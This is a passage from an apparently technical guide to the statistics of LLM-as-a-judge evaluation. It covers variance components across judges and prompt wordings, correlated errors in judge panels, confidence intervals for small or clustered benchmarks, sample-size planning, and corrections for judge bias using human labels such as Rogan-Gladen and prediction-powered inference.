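Repeating the same call is the least efficient way to use a fixed number of calls. Kishore considers only designs in which every judge uses every wording, but that is necessary only for estimating the variance components. Four judges, each with a different wording, would take the same four calls per answer as two judges with two wordings, but would divide every error term by four. This would raise the generalizability coefficient from 0.88 to 1.089 / (1.089 + 0.386 / 4) = 0.92.

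These figures treat the judges as a sample from a larger group. If the three judges are the only ones of interest, the generalizability coefficient for the last design rises from 0.93 to 0.98, because the panel's preferences count as part of what the scores are meant to measure.

A leaderboard is meant to distinguish between systems rather than between individual answers, so differences between items count as error. The most important judge component is then system×judge, the tendency of a judge to favour particular systems. Messing's framework for evaluation error does not yet include this component, so it is better suited to estimating the uncertainty of one system's score than the uncertainty of the gap between two systems' scores.

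### More runs or more items

For one system's average score from one judge, with k runs on each of n items, the trade-off is simple:

variance of the average = (item variance + run variance / k) / n

Suppose differences between items account for 55.3% of the variance of single scores and run noise for 44.7%. Averaging five runs per item reduces the variance of the mean score to 0.553 + 0.447 / 5 = 0.642 of its single-run value, which cuts the standard error by 20%. Doubling the number of items, with one run each, halves the variance and cuts the standard error by 29%, and it takes two-fifths as many judge calls as five runs per item. Even an unlimited number of runs on the original items would cut the standard error by only 26%.

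Repeated runs make more sense when new items take a lot of resources, for example because the system has to work for an hour on each. If producing an item and its answer takes c times the resources of a judge call, the most efficient number of runs per item is √(c × run variance / item variance). With the variance shares above, this is about one when c is 1 and about three when c is 10.

Errors that all runs of one judge share never average out. If M judges grade all the items, the variance becomes

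judge variance / M + (item variance + item×judge variance / M + run variance / (Mk)) / n

The first term does not depend on n or k, and it can dominate. Messing analysed 141 items from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, with three judges. Differences in the judges' overall leniency made up 43.8% of the variance of the average score. Interactions between judges and items added 16.7%, and interactions between judges and wordings added 12.4%. Run noise contributed less than 0.5%. Going from one judge and one wording to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and eight runs would cut it by only about another 5%, at 120 times the cost of the original design.

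Messing also projected how much developers could inflate a rating by submitting 27 variants of a model to a leaderboard and publishing only the best. With about 3,500 votes per model, the expected gain was 10 Elo points under human voting, 41 with one judge and one wording, and 7 with an average over three judges and five wordings.

Essay grading shows the same pattern with more judges. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 judges scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The harshest and the most lenient judge were 219 points apart on average, although all 12 correlated similarly with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56). One or two runs were enough for a judge to reproduce its own scores well, but averaging runs did not make it as accurate as a human grader.

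*MÖVE* compared ten runs of one judge with single runs of three judges. The standard deviation between judges was two to four times the standard deviation between runs. The ratio of variances is the square of this, roughly 5 to 17, though *MÖVE* describes the two-to-four figure as the ratio of variances.

### Models that look for the cause

Variance components measure how much judges differ, but not why. A mixed-effects model can include possible reasons, such as the length of an answer, alongside random effects for items and judges. A Bayesian version starts with a prior distribution for each unknown quantity and updates it with the data to give a range of plausible values. This helps with small samples, although with only three judges the prior can strongly influence the result.

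Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, propose a Bayesian framework that evaluates the judge and the systems at the same time. For scores from 1 to 10, it assumes that each answer has a position φ on a continuous scale, which cutpoints divide into the ten scores:

log-odds(score ≤ s) = cₛ − φ

φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × system

The model estimates the cutpoints cₛ from the data, so the step from 4 to 5 need not be as large as the step from 8 to 9. "Grader" is +1 for the automated judge and −1 for a human, so the difference between them is 2β₁. If this difference is −1 and the human would score half of the answers 8 or higher, the judge would score only 27% of all the answers 8 or higher.

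The developer can then add a term for each suspected bias.

| Question | Term to add |
|---|---|
| Does a judge favour its own model family? | Grader×system |
| Do graders disagree about particular items? | Grader×item |
| Do longer answers get higher scores? | Answer length |
| Do automated judges as a group differ from people? | A shared average for each group of graders |

Testing for self-preference requires more than one grader, since a judge from family A may score system A higher than system B because system A is better. If human graders put the gap between the two systems at 0.5 and the judge puts it at 1.2, the extra 0.7 is evidence of favouritism.

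The length term needs the same care, because longer answers may really be better. Kishore therefore tested whether length predicted the difference between the judges' scores and the human scores. In the simulated data, which Kishore had built to include a length bias, the judges gave an extra 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length. The usual checks missed this bias. The judges' average still had a generalizability coefficient of 0.93 and a correlation of 0.88 with the human average. Because all the judges rewarded length, part of the bias counted as real differences between answers.

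The framework can also explain a low agreement score. In one example, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero. When Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average leniency from the model's predictions, alpha rose substantially, so most of the disagreement was about how high to score rather than which answers were better. All their examples use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not how common these biases are in real judges.

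### Item response theory

Exam designers use item response theory to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, the graded answers take the place of the students, and four versions of the grading prompt take the place of the questions. They are the original prompt, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. Under the graded response model, the probability that answer j receives at least score k with prompt p is

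P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αₚ(θⱼ − βₚₖ)))

Here θⱼ is the answer's underlying quality, and αₚ measures how sharply the scores change with quality under that prompt. The threshold βₚₖ is the quality at which the answer has an even chance of scoring k or more. Suppose α is 2, θ is 0.5, and the thresholds for scores of 4 and 5 are 0 and 1. The answer then has a 73% chance of scoring at least 4 and a 27% chance of scoring 5, which leaves a 46% chance of scoring exactly 4.

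The fitted model gives each answer an estimated quality and a variance for the uncertainty of that estimate. The marginal reliability is

ρ = variance of the estimates / (variance of the estimates + average uncertainty variance)

The study tested seven judges at temperature 0. It required a marginal reliability (ρ) of at least 0.7 and a value of at most 0.1 on a measure of how much small prompt changes affected the judge. No judge met both requirements on every criterion. When rating whether a chatbot's reply was understandable, all seven had a marginal reliability between 0.34 and 0.53. On image tasks, their reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, but their scores had almost no correlation with human scores.

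As discussed in the previous section, such coefficients depend on how varied the answers are. This is a particular problem here because the understandability scale had only two values. Even if a judge draws the line between them perfectly, and in the same place under every prompt, its scores don't show how far above or below the line an answer lies. If quality follows the bell curve that the statistical model assumes, this flawless judge has a marginal reliability of 0.64 when half of the answers pass and only 0.22 when 95% pass. Both values fail the 0.7 test, so a low value does not prove that a model is unfit to judge.

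The study's own test of rating scales supports this. The conference slides for *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* show marginal reliability, averaged over the judges, rising from about 0.71 to 0.93 when a five-point scale replaced the original ones. The first average includes two criteria with two-point scales that the second leaves out. For the three criteria in both averages, changing only the scale still clearly improved reliability, from 0.80 to 0.93.

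### Panels and correlated errors

A developer who doubts a judge can replace it or add others. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, from July 2026, tested both options with Qwen 3 models of increasing size and successive releases of MiniMax. On LLMBar, the set of tricky comparisons, moving from the smallest Qwen model to the next size raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. None of the nine comparisons between consecutive MiniMax releases showed a significant change. No judge was best on every dataset, so developers need to test an upgrade on their own task.

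Adding votes from the same judge did little to improve accuracy, because of the correlated errors described earlier. The study predicted the accuracy of a majority vote with a beta-binomial model, in which the judge's chance of being right varies from item to item. A high correlation means that this chance is close to 0 or 1 on most items, so further votes mostly repeat the first. For example, a judge that is right 70% of the time would reach 84% with five independent votes, but only 71% if the votes had a correlation of 0.68. On LLMBar, the study's predictions had a median error of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 for predictions that assumed independence. Panels of different models were also less accurate than independent votes would be.

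A simple formula expresses the loss. If any two judges' errors have the correlation r, the average of k judges is as noisy as the average of

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. This is the effective number of judges, and it can never exceed 1/r.

| Correlation | 3 judges | 9 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

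*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation among nine judges from seven model families. Each judge labelled how the two sentences in a pair relate, and the correct answer was the majority of 100 human labels. The average correlation was 0.39, which gives 2.2 effective judges. The panel was right 72% of the time, whereas a simulation with independent errors predicted about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items.

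Choosing judges from different companies helped only slightly. The average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and the three most similar pairs were all from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

However, judges can't realistically be expected to be completely independent. Kohli also drew ten human labels at random for each item, and these counted as only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, because people too tend to make the same mistakes on ambiguous items. Part of the correlation therefore comes from the items rather than from similarity between the judges.

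A panel with a low effective number of votes may still be worthwhile. Kohli's panel was no better than its best member, apart from a negligible lead on one dataset, but a developer needs gold labels to know which member is best. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt amounted to only about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel was more accurate than any one of them. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a new family added more than a new prompt.

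The effective number describes the reliability of a single verdict. On a leaderboard, errors that the judges share on individual items average out over many items, as long as the errors do not favour particular systems. But if all the judges reward long answers, a system that writes long answers gains an advantage throughout the benchmark, and adding items, or adding judges with the same preference, will not remove it.

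## Confidence intervals for a system's judge score

A system's leaderboard score is usually the average of the judge's scores over n items, and its standard error is s/√n, as in the first section. For pass-or-fail verdicts with pass rate p, this is approximately √(p(1 − p)/n).

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out this approach for language models. The confidence interval is for the average score this judge would give the system on a large population of similar items.

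### Items that come in groups

The formula assumes that the items are independent. Five questions about one text are not, because a system that misunderstands the text may get all five wrong. The same goes for several turns of one conversation. Miller's clustered standard error adds a term for this:

variance of the average = s²/n + (2/n²) × sum of (scoreᵢ − average)(scoreⱼ − average)

The sum runs over all pairs of items in the same group. It is positive if scores within a group tend to be high or low together.

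The ten scores from the first section had an average of 7.5 and a standard error of 0.5. If they came from five two-turn conversations, with scores of (5, 6), (6, 7), (7, 8), (8, 9) and (9, 10), the standard error would be larger. In the first conversation, the scores are 2.5 and 1.5 below average, and the product of these deviations is 3.75. The products for the five conversations add up to 8.75, so the variance of the average is 0.25 + 2 × 8.75 / 100 = 0.425, and the standard error rises from 0.5 to 0.65.

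Even 0.65 is a little low, because the formula underestimates the standard error when there are few groups. If the groups are the same size, a simpler method is to average each one and treat the five averages as the data, which gives a standard error of 1.58 / √5 = 0.71. With only five data points, the multiplier should also be 2.78 (from the t distribution) instead of 1.96. The interval then runs from 5.5 to 9.5, about twice as wide as the original 6.5 to 8.5.

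When items come in groups of m and scores within a group have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Miller measured this increase on three benchmarks with Anthropic's models. The values in the last column below are calculated backwards from this formula and are only rough, because the calculation treats all groups as the same size.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Increase in standard error | Implied correlation |
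|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 times | 0.54 |
| MGSM (maths questions in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 times | 0.28 |
| RACE-H (questions about passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 times | 0.09 |

The correction doesn't always change the conclusion. *JudgeSense* drew its 250 relevance items from only 50 topics, but when it recomputed its intervals by resampling whole source records, every effect of rewording remained clearly above zero.

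Confidence intervals are harder to get right when a benchmark has many items but few groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew 100 maths problems from a pool in which many problems shared a template. The score's standard deviation across draws was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. The ordinary 95% interval was about as wide in both cases, so its coverage fell from 99% with 100 templates to 51% with 10.

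Resampling whole templates raised the coverage only to 85%. On a coding benchmark, intervals from the same method contained the true score 53% of the time when 40 tasks came from two repositories, and never when they came from one, because resampling a single group always gives the same tasks. Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results and widens the ordinary interval by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), which restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for simple accuracy.

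The right group is the unit that would be drawn afresh in a new version of the benchmark. Qiu tested the ordinary interval on MATH-500, a set of maths problems labelled by subject and difficulty, and found that it covered the true score 99% of the time when every draw had the same mix of subjects and difficulties. Treating each combination of subject and difficulty as a group gave a ρ of 0.40, which wrongly suggests that this interval is far too narrow.

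### Comparing two systems on the same items

Leaderboards usually give every system the same items, so a comparison can use the difference between the two scores on each item. An item's difference deviates from the average difference by a − b, where a and b are the two scores' deviations from their own averages. Squaring this gives a² + b² − 2ab, and averaging over items gives

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

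If both systems' scores have a standard deviation of s and a correlation of r, the variance of the difference between their scores on an item is 2s²(1 − r), and the standard error of the average difference over n items is s√(2(1 − r)/n).

Suppose two systems average 7.25 and 7.00 on the same 400 items, with a standard deviation of 2 each and a correlation of 0.6 between their scores. Each average has a standard error of 0.10, so the separate intervals are 7.05 to 7.45 and 6.80 to 7.20, which overlap. If the systems had answered different items, the difference would have a standard error of √(0.10² + 0.10²) = 0.14 and an interval from −0.03 to 0.53. The paired standard error is 2√(2 × 0.4 / 400) = 0.089, which gives an interval from 0.07 to 0.43, so the first system is clearly ahead. Pairing reduces the variance of the difference by 60%, the same reduction as increasing the number of items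 from 400 to 1,000 without pairing.

Checking whether two systems' confidence intervals overlap is a poor test of whether their scores differ, even when the samples are independent. Two equally wide 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the averages differ by 3.9 times the standard error of one average, but a difference of 2.8 times that standard error is enough for the 95% interval of the difference to exclude zero.

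The correlation is usually positive because both systems score lower on hard items and on topics the judge grades harshly. Random variation between runs and between generated answers is independent for the two systems, so it weakens the correlation. Wang illustrates both effects on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 coding questions. For two typical models at around 50% accuracy, a gap must be about 11 points to be statistically significant in an unpaired comparison and 8 points in a paired one. Averaging over repeated answers reduces the required gap to between 2 and 4 points.

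If the items come in groups, the clustered formula applies to the differences in the same way as to scores.

### What to resample

A bootstrap should resample the units that the study drew independently and keep everything that belongs to a unit together.

| Data | What to resample | What to keep together |
|---|---|---|
| One run on each independent item | Items | Nothing else |
| Several items per text or conversation | Texts or conversations | All their items |
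| Several runs per item | Items | All runs on the item |
| Two systems on the same items | Items | Both systems' scores |
| A fixed benchmark, with no claim about other items | Runs within each item | The full set of items |

For example, *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) had a judge score four similar answers to each prompt, then resampled the prompts, keeping each prompt's four answers together.

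As the first section explained, the standard error from resampling items already includes run noise, even with one run per item. Suppose the variance is 3.6 between items and 0.4 between runs on the same item. With one run on each of 200 items, the standard error is √((3.6 + 0.4) / 200) = 0.141. With five runs per item, it is √((3.6 + 0.4/5) / 200) = 0.136.

A common mistake is to treat the five runs on 200 items as 1,000 independent scores, which gives 0.063, less than half the correct figure. Resampling items and then runs within each chosen item gives a figure that is too large, because the item averages already contain run noise and the second step adds most of it again. The difference is tiny here (0.137 instead of 0.136) but would be larger for a judge whose scores vary more between runs.

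Resampling only the runs is right for a claim about these exact 200 items. The standard error is then √(0.4 / (5 × 200)) = 0.02. This formula is better than a bootstrap when there are few runs, because resampling five runs understates their variance by a fifth and resampling two understates it by half.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), also distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of questions. It analyses 22 models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's summary, the usual s/√n interval is valid for accuracy on the wider population but too wide for accuracy on the benchmark itself. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population.

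Keller and colleagues also fitted a mixed model, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the system's ability and the question's difficulty. It gave narrower intervals for the wider population but required more assumptions. NIST holds that no single formula suits every evaluation and that evaluators should state which kind of accuracy they mean.

None of these methods accounts for errors shared by all the runs, such as those from the prompt wording or the choice of judge. If every item is graded by several judges or with several wordings, a bootstrap has to resample the judges or wordings as well. Three judges are too few for that, so the variance components in the previous section are a better guide.

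Setting a judge's temperature to zero doesn't necessarily reduce the standard error. Miller explains why for the answers of the system under test, and the same arithmetic applies to a judge. Suppose the judge's probability of passing an item is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items. Single verdicts then have a variance of 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from the items and 1/6 from sampling. Temperature zero removes the sampling noise, but the judge now always passes items whose probability was above one half and always fails those below it. The variance between items rises to 1/4, so the standard error is no smaller, and further runs can no longer reduce it. Averaging many runs at the original temperature would bring the variance close to 1/12, as would averaging the verdict probabilities themselves if the judge answers with a single token.

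### Small samples and scores near the ends of the scale

The normal interval is unreliable for pass rates near 0% and 100%, as it is for rare disagreements in a repeat study. If a system passes all 20 items, the interval has zero width, as if the pass rate were known exactly. If it passes 19, the interval extends above 100%.

The Wilson interval avoids this. The normal interval uses the variance at the observed pass rate, whereas the Wilson interval considers each possible true rate, with the variance that goes with it, and keeps those that are compatible with the result:

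(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Two other options are the exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval, which uses the binomial distribution directly, and a Bayesian interval. The simplest Bayesian version treats all pass rates as equally likely before seeing the data. After S passes and F failures, the posterior distribution of the pass rate is Beta(S + 1, F + 1), and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

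| Method | 19 of 20 pass | 20 of 20 pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 85.4% to 104.6% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 76.4% to 99.1% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Exact | 75.1% to 99.9% | 83.2% to 100% |
| Bayesian | 76.2% to 98.8% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) responded to Miller's recommendation of normal intervals in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies these intervals for large samples. In the paper's simulations with 100 items, 95% normal intervals covered the true pass rate only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse with fewer items. The paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

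Their simulations gave the Bayesian interval a slight advantage, because they drew the true pass rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval assumes, which guarantees correct coverage on average. But in further tests with other distributions, the Bayesian interval's coverage was generally at least as high as the normal interval's.

Coverage can also be poor at particular pass rates even when the average is good. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) checked individual combinations of pass rate and sample size. The Wilson interval's coverage was usually within 2.5 points of the intended 95%, but it fell to 89% with 11 items and a true pass rate of 95%. The exact interval's coverage was almost always above 95%. Wilson is therefore a sensible default, and the exact interval suits cases where overconfidence would do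 serious harm.

Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller less than their title suggests. They accept normal intervals for benchmarks with thousands of items, and Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. But many specialised benchmarks have far fewer, and large ones are often split into small subsets that are scored separately.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, extended the simulations to numeric scores and samples of 15 to 100 items. For an average numeric score, Arawjo recommends calculating a t interval on a log-odds scale and converting it back to the original scale, so that it stays within that scale's limits. To compare two pass rates on the same items, Arawjo recommends the Bonett-Price interval, which had better worst-case coverage than the paired Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues.

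The Bonett-Price interval adds one to each count of disagreements before applying the usual formula. Suppose that, out of 50 items, system A passes 8 that B fails, and B passes 2 that A fails. The normal paired interval for A's lead runs from 0.1 to 23.9 points, which just excludes zero. The Bonett-Price interval uses counts of 9 and 3 out of 52 and runs from −1.1 to 24.2 points, which includes zero, so A's lead is no longer clear.

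Both papers advise against bootstrap intervals for small samples, and Arawjo sets the threshold at 100 items. For the ten scores from the first section, the bootstrap interval of 6.6 to 8.4 is too narrow, while a t interval runs from 6.4 to 8.6. The bootstrap interval is narrower because resampling slightly understates the variance and does not account for the uncertainty of estimating it from only ten scores.

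### How many items a comparison needs

Before running an evaluation, a developer can calculate how many items it takes to detect a given difference. Miller's formula for a paired comparison is, with the usual settings,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the differences / (difference to detect)²

The 1.96 gives a 95% interval, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance that the interval will exclude zero if the difference is real. Without the 0.84, the interval would include zero about half the time even with a real difference of that size.

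The variance of the differences should come from a pilot or earlier results. If neither is available, it can be estimated as p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of one of the systems. Wang found that the variance is close to this value on many benchmarks, which implies a correlation of about 0.5 between similar systems. The first two rows below use this estimate. The third row gives the sample sizes for independent samples. The last row uses the numeric scores from the earlier example, whose differences have a variance of 3.2, and one point in that row means 0.1 on the ten-point scale.

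| Comparison | 1 point | 3 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rates near 50%, same items | 19,600 | 2,180 | 785 |
| Pass rates near 80%, same items | 12,600 | 1,400 | 500 |
| Pass rates near 50%, different items for each system | 39,200 each | 4,360 each | 1,570 each |
| Scores out of ten, same items | 2,510 | 280 | 100 |

A benchmark with a few hundred items can therefore detect a 5-point difference in pass rates only under favourable conditions, and most benchmarks cannot detect a 1-point difference. Numeric scores need fewer items here because the score differences on individual items are small relative to the scale. That advantage disappears if the judge gives almost every answer an 8 and the real differences between systems shrink too.

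The correlation between two systems' results matters as much as their pass rates. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) calculates that distinguishing a 65% pass rate from 60% takes 1,028 shared items if the correlation is 0.3, compared with about 1,470 items per system if the systems are tested on different items. Averaging several answers per question can also help. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, using ten answers instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

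When items are grouped, the required number of items is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is now the correlation of the differences within a group. With five questions per text and a ρ of 0.2, detecting a 3-point difference near 50% takes about 3,920 items instead of 2,180. Adding items to each group may hardly help. With the ρ of 0.74 that Qiu found for maths templates, going from five to ten problems per template reduces the standard error of a single system's score by only about 2%, so a developer should add templates instead.

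NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of public AI institutes, recommends weighing the number of items and trials against the budget in this way. Existing leaderboards often have too few items. Kotawala found that MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions were too few to give an 80% chance of detecting the gap in four of the nine neighbouring pairs in its top ten. The count rose to six when Kotawala treated the benchmark's 14 subjects as groups. Six is the relevant count if a new version might cover different subjects, while four is better if it would cover the same 14 in the same proportions.

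## Correcting for judge errors with human labels

A narrow interval can still miss the true value if a judge's grades are consistently too high or too low. Suppose a judge passes 600 of a system's 1,000 answers, which gives a 95% interval of 57% to 63%. If the judge passes many bad answers, only 50% of the answers may actually be good. To find and remove this kind of error, a developer needs gold labels, which usually come from people.

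### Sensitivity, specificity and the Rogan-Gladen correction

Two rates describe the errors of a pass-or-fail judge. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and 500 of the 1,000 answers are good. It passes 450 of the good answers and 150 of the bad ones, which makes 600. In general,

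judged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this example, the formula gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50. The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad answers equally often.

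This judge's raw score is too high for systems whose true rate is below 75% and too low for those above it, because a better system produces fewer bad answers for the judge to wrongly accept and more good ones for it to wrongly reject.

Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, so the interval has to allow for their errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate as

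[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the judged rate on n items and θ is the corrected rate. The sensitivity q₁ is estimated from m₁ good answers, and the specificity q₀ from m₀ bad ones. With 100 labels of each kind, the variance is (0.00024 + 0.000525 + 0.000225) / 0.36 = 0.00275. The standard error is 0.052, and the interval runs from 0.40 to 0.60, more than three times as wide as the uncorrected one. About three quarters of the variance comes from the 200 labels, so with unlimited judge calls the interval would still run from 0.41 to 0.59.

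Lee and colleagues recommend a slightly adjusted version for small samples, which gives 0.39 to 0.60 here. They simulated a judge with these same error rates, using 1,000 items and 200 labels. Their interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, whatever that rate was. The uncorrected interval almost never contained it, except at a few true rates.

Specificity is hard to estimate for a good system because few of its answers are bad. If only 5% are bad, finding 100 of them takes about 2,000 labels. With too few labels, the correction can give an impossible negative rate, which happens whenever the judged rate is below 1 − the estimated specificity. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) audited models that recommend titles from a catalogue. For one catalogue, it estimated specificity from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

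### When a judge's errors differ between systems

If a judge has the same error rates for every system, its raw scores keep the systems in the right order but shrink the gaps between them. The judged gap is J times the true gap, so with a J of 0.6, a true lead of 5 points appears as 3 points. If the error rates differ between systems, the raw scores can reverse the order.

| System | True rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Judged rate |
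|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Y | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.56 |

Y is better, but the judge passes 30% of X's bad answers and only 15% of Y's, perhaps because X's mistakes are more persuasive.

A developer who has labels only for X might use X's error rates to correct both scores. Y's corrected rate then becomes (0.5625 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.44, and X's false lead grows from about 4 points to about 6. Correcting Y's score with its own specificity gives the right rate, 0.55.

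Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger error of this kind in real data. Judges read the reasoning of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, with the final answer removed. On biology questions, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with labels for Qwen's answers put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49. Mistral Large separated good from bad answers tolerably well for Qwen (a J of 0.38) but hardly at all for Gemma (0.09). Correcting each model's score with labels for its own answers gave an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

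Fiedler advises developers to report J for each system, along with the difference in J and its interval. A difference in J is a useful warning sign, but equal values don't guarantee equal errors. For example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on one system, and 0.8 for both on another, has a J of 0.6 on each. But if half of each system's answers are good, the judge passes 60% of the first system's answers and 50% of the second's.

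In Fiedler's results on maths questions, the interval for the difference in Mistral Large's J included zero, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were almost level. The judge's sensitivity was 6 points lower for Gemma, and the interval for that difference excluded zero. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately is therefore safer than comparing J alone.

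A judge's errors are especially likely to distort a ranking when the systems are better than the judge. Suppose a judge grades yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own. A system then loses a point whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove that if every system is right wherever the judge is right, such a judge reverses the entire ranking. Real systems don't fully meet this condition, but when Dorner and colleagues replaced the answer key of MMLU, a general-knowledge test, with the answers of Llama 3 70B, which was right on 79% of the questions, the order of the top ten models changed substantially.

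### Prediction-powered inference

Another correction, prediction-powered inference (PPI), does not need sensitivity or specificity. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. For one system, it works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the system's answers and have people label them.
2. Run the judge on those answers and on a larger set of unlabelled ones.
3. On the labelled answers, subtract the judge's score from the human score and average the differences.
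4. Add this average to the judge's average on the unlabelled answers.

Suppose people pass 100 of 200 labelled answers and the judge passes 120 of the same 200. The average human-minus-judge difference is −0.10. If the judge passes 60% of 1,000 unlabelled answers, the corrected estimate of the human pass rate is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. The same steps work for scores from 1 to 10, and for the gap between two systems if each item's score is the difference between the two systems' scores.

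The variance of the estimate is the variance of the judge's scores divided by the number of unlabelled answers, plus the variance of the differences between human and judge scores divided by the number of labelled answers. Here it is 0.24 / 1,000 + 0.19 / 200 = 0.00119, which gives a margin of 6.8 points either way. The 200 human labels alone would give a margin of 6.9 points, so adding the judge's scores barely narrows it.

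A refinement called PPI++ fixes this by giving the judge a weight λ:

estimate = human average on labelled answers + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled answers − judge's average on labelled answers)

The term in brackets indicates whether the labelled sample happened to be easier or harder than the rest. Say people pass 54% of the labelled answers, and the judge passes 63% of those but 60% of the others. The labelled answers were probably a little better than average, so the estimate should be a little below 54%. With λ = 1, the formula is the original method and gives 51%. With λ = 0, it ignores the judge and gives 54%. The variance is lowest at

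λ = covariance of human and judge scores / ((1 + m/n) × variance of judge scores)

where m is the number of labelled answers and n the number of unlabelled ones. In the example, λ is 0.15 / (1.2 × 0.24) = 0.52, and the estimate is 52.4%. A judge that is unrelated to the human labels gets a weight near zero and does little harm.

The next table compares the methods for the original example, in which half of the answers are good. All but the first use 200 labels.

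| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.57 to 0.63 |
| Human labels alone | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| PPI, unweighted | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| PPI, weighted | 0.44 to 0.56 |

The Rogan-Gladen interval is wider than the one from the labels alone because the correction uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. It does not use the direct evidence they give of the true rate, which is that 100 of 200 randomly chosen answers were good.

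### The dispute over which correction to use

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this result is general. With large random samples and an imperfect judge that does better than chance, even unweighted PPI has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen. For pass-or-fail labels, weighted PPI has the lowest variance that any standard method can reach.

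They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and human labels for 10% of the votes. The average width of the 90% intervals was 0.27 to 0.30 with weighted PPI, 0.35 to 0.44 with unweighted PPI, and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan-Gladen, which makes the Rogan-Gladen intervals almost useless for estimating a win rate.

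However, 10% of the votes was only 41 to 49 labels per pair of models. The ordinary formula, applied to these labels alone, would have given intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so even the best correction did not improve on ignoring the judge. The judges were weak, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46, and estimating λ from so few labels adds uncertainty.

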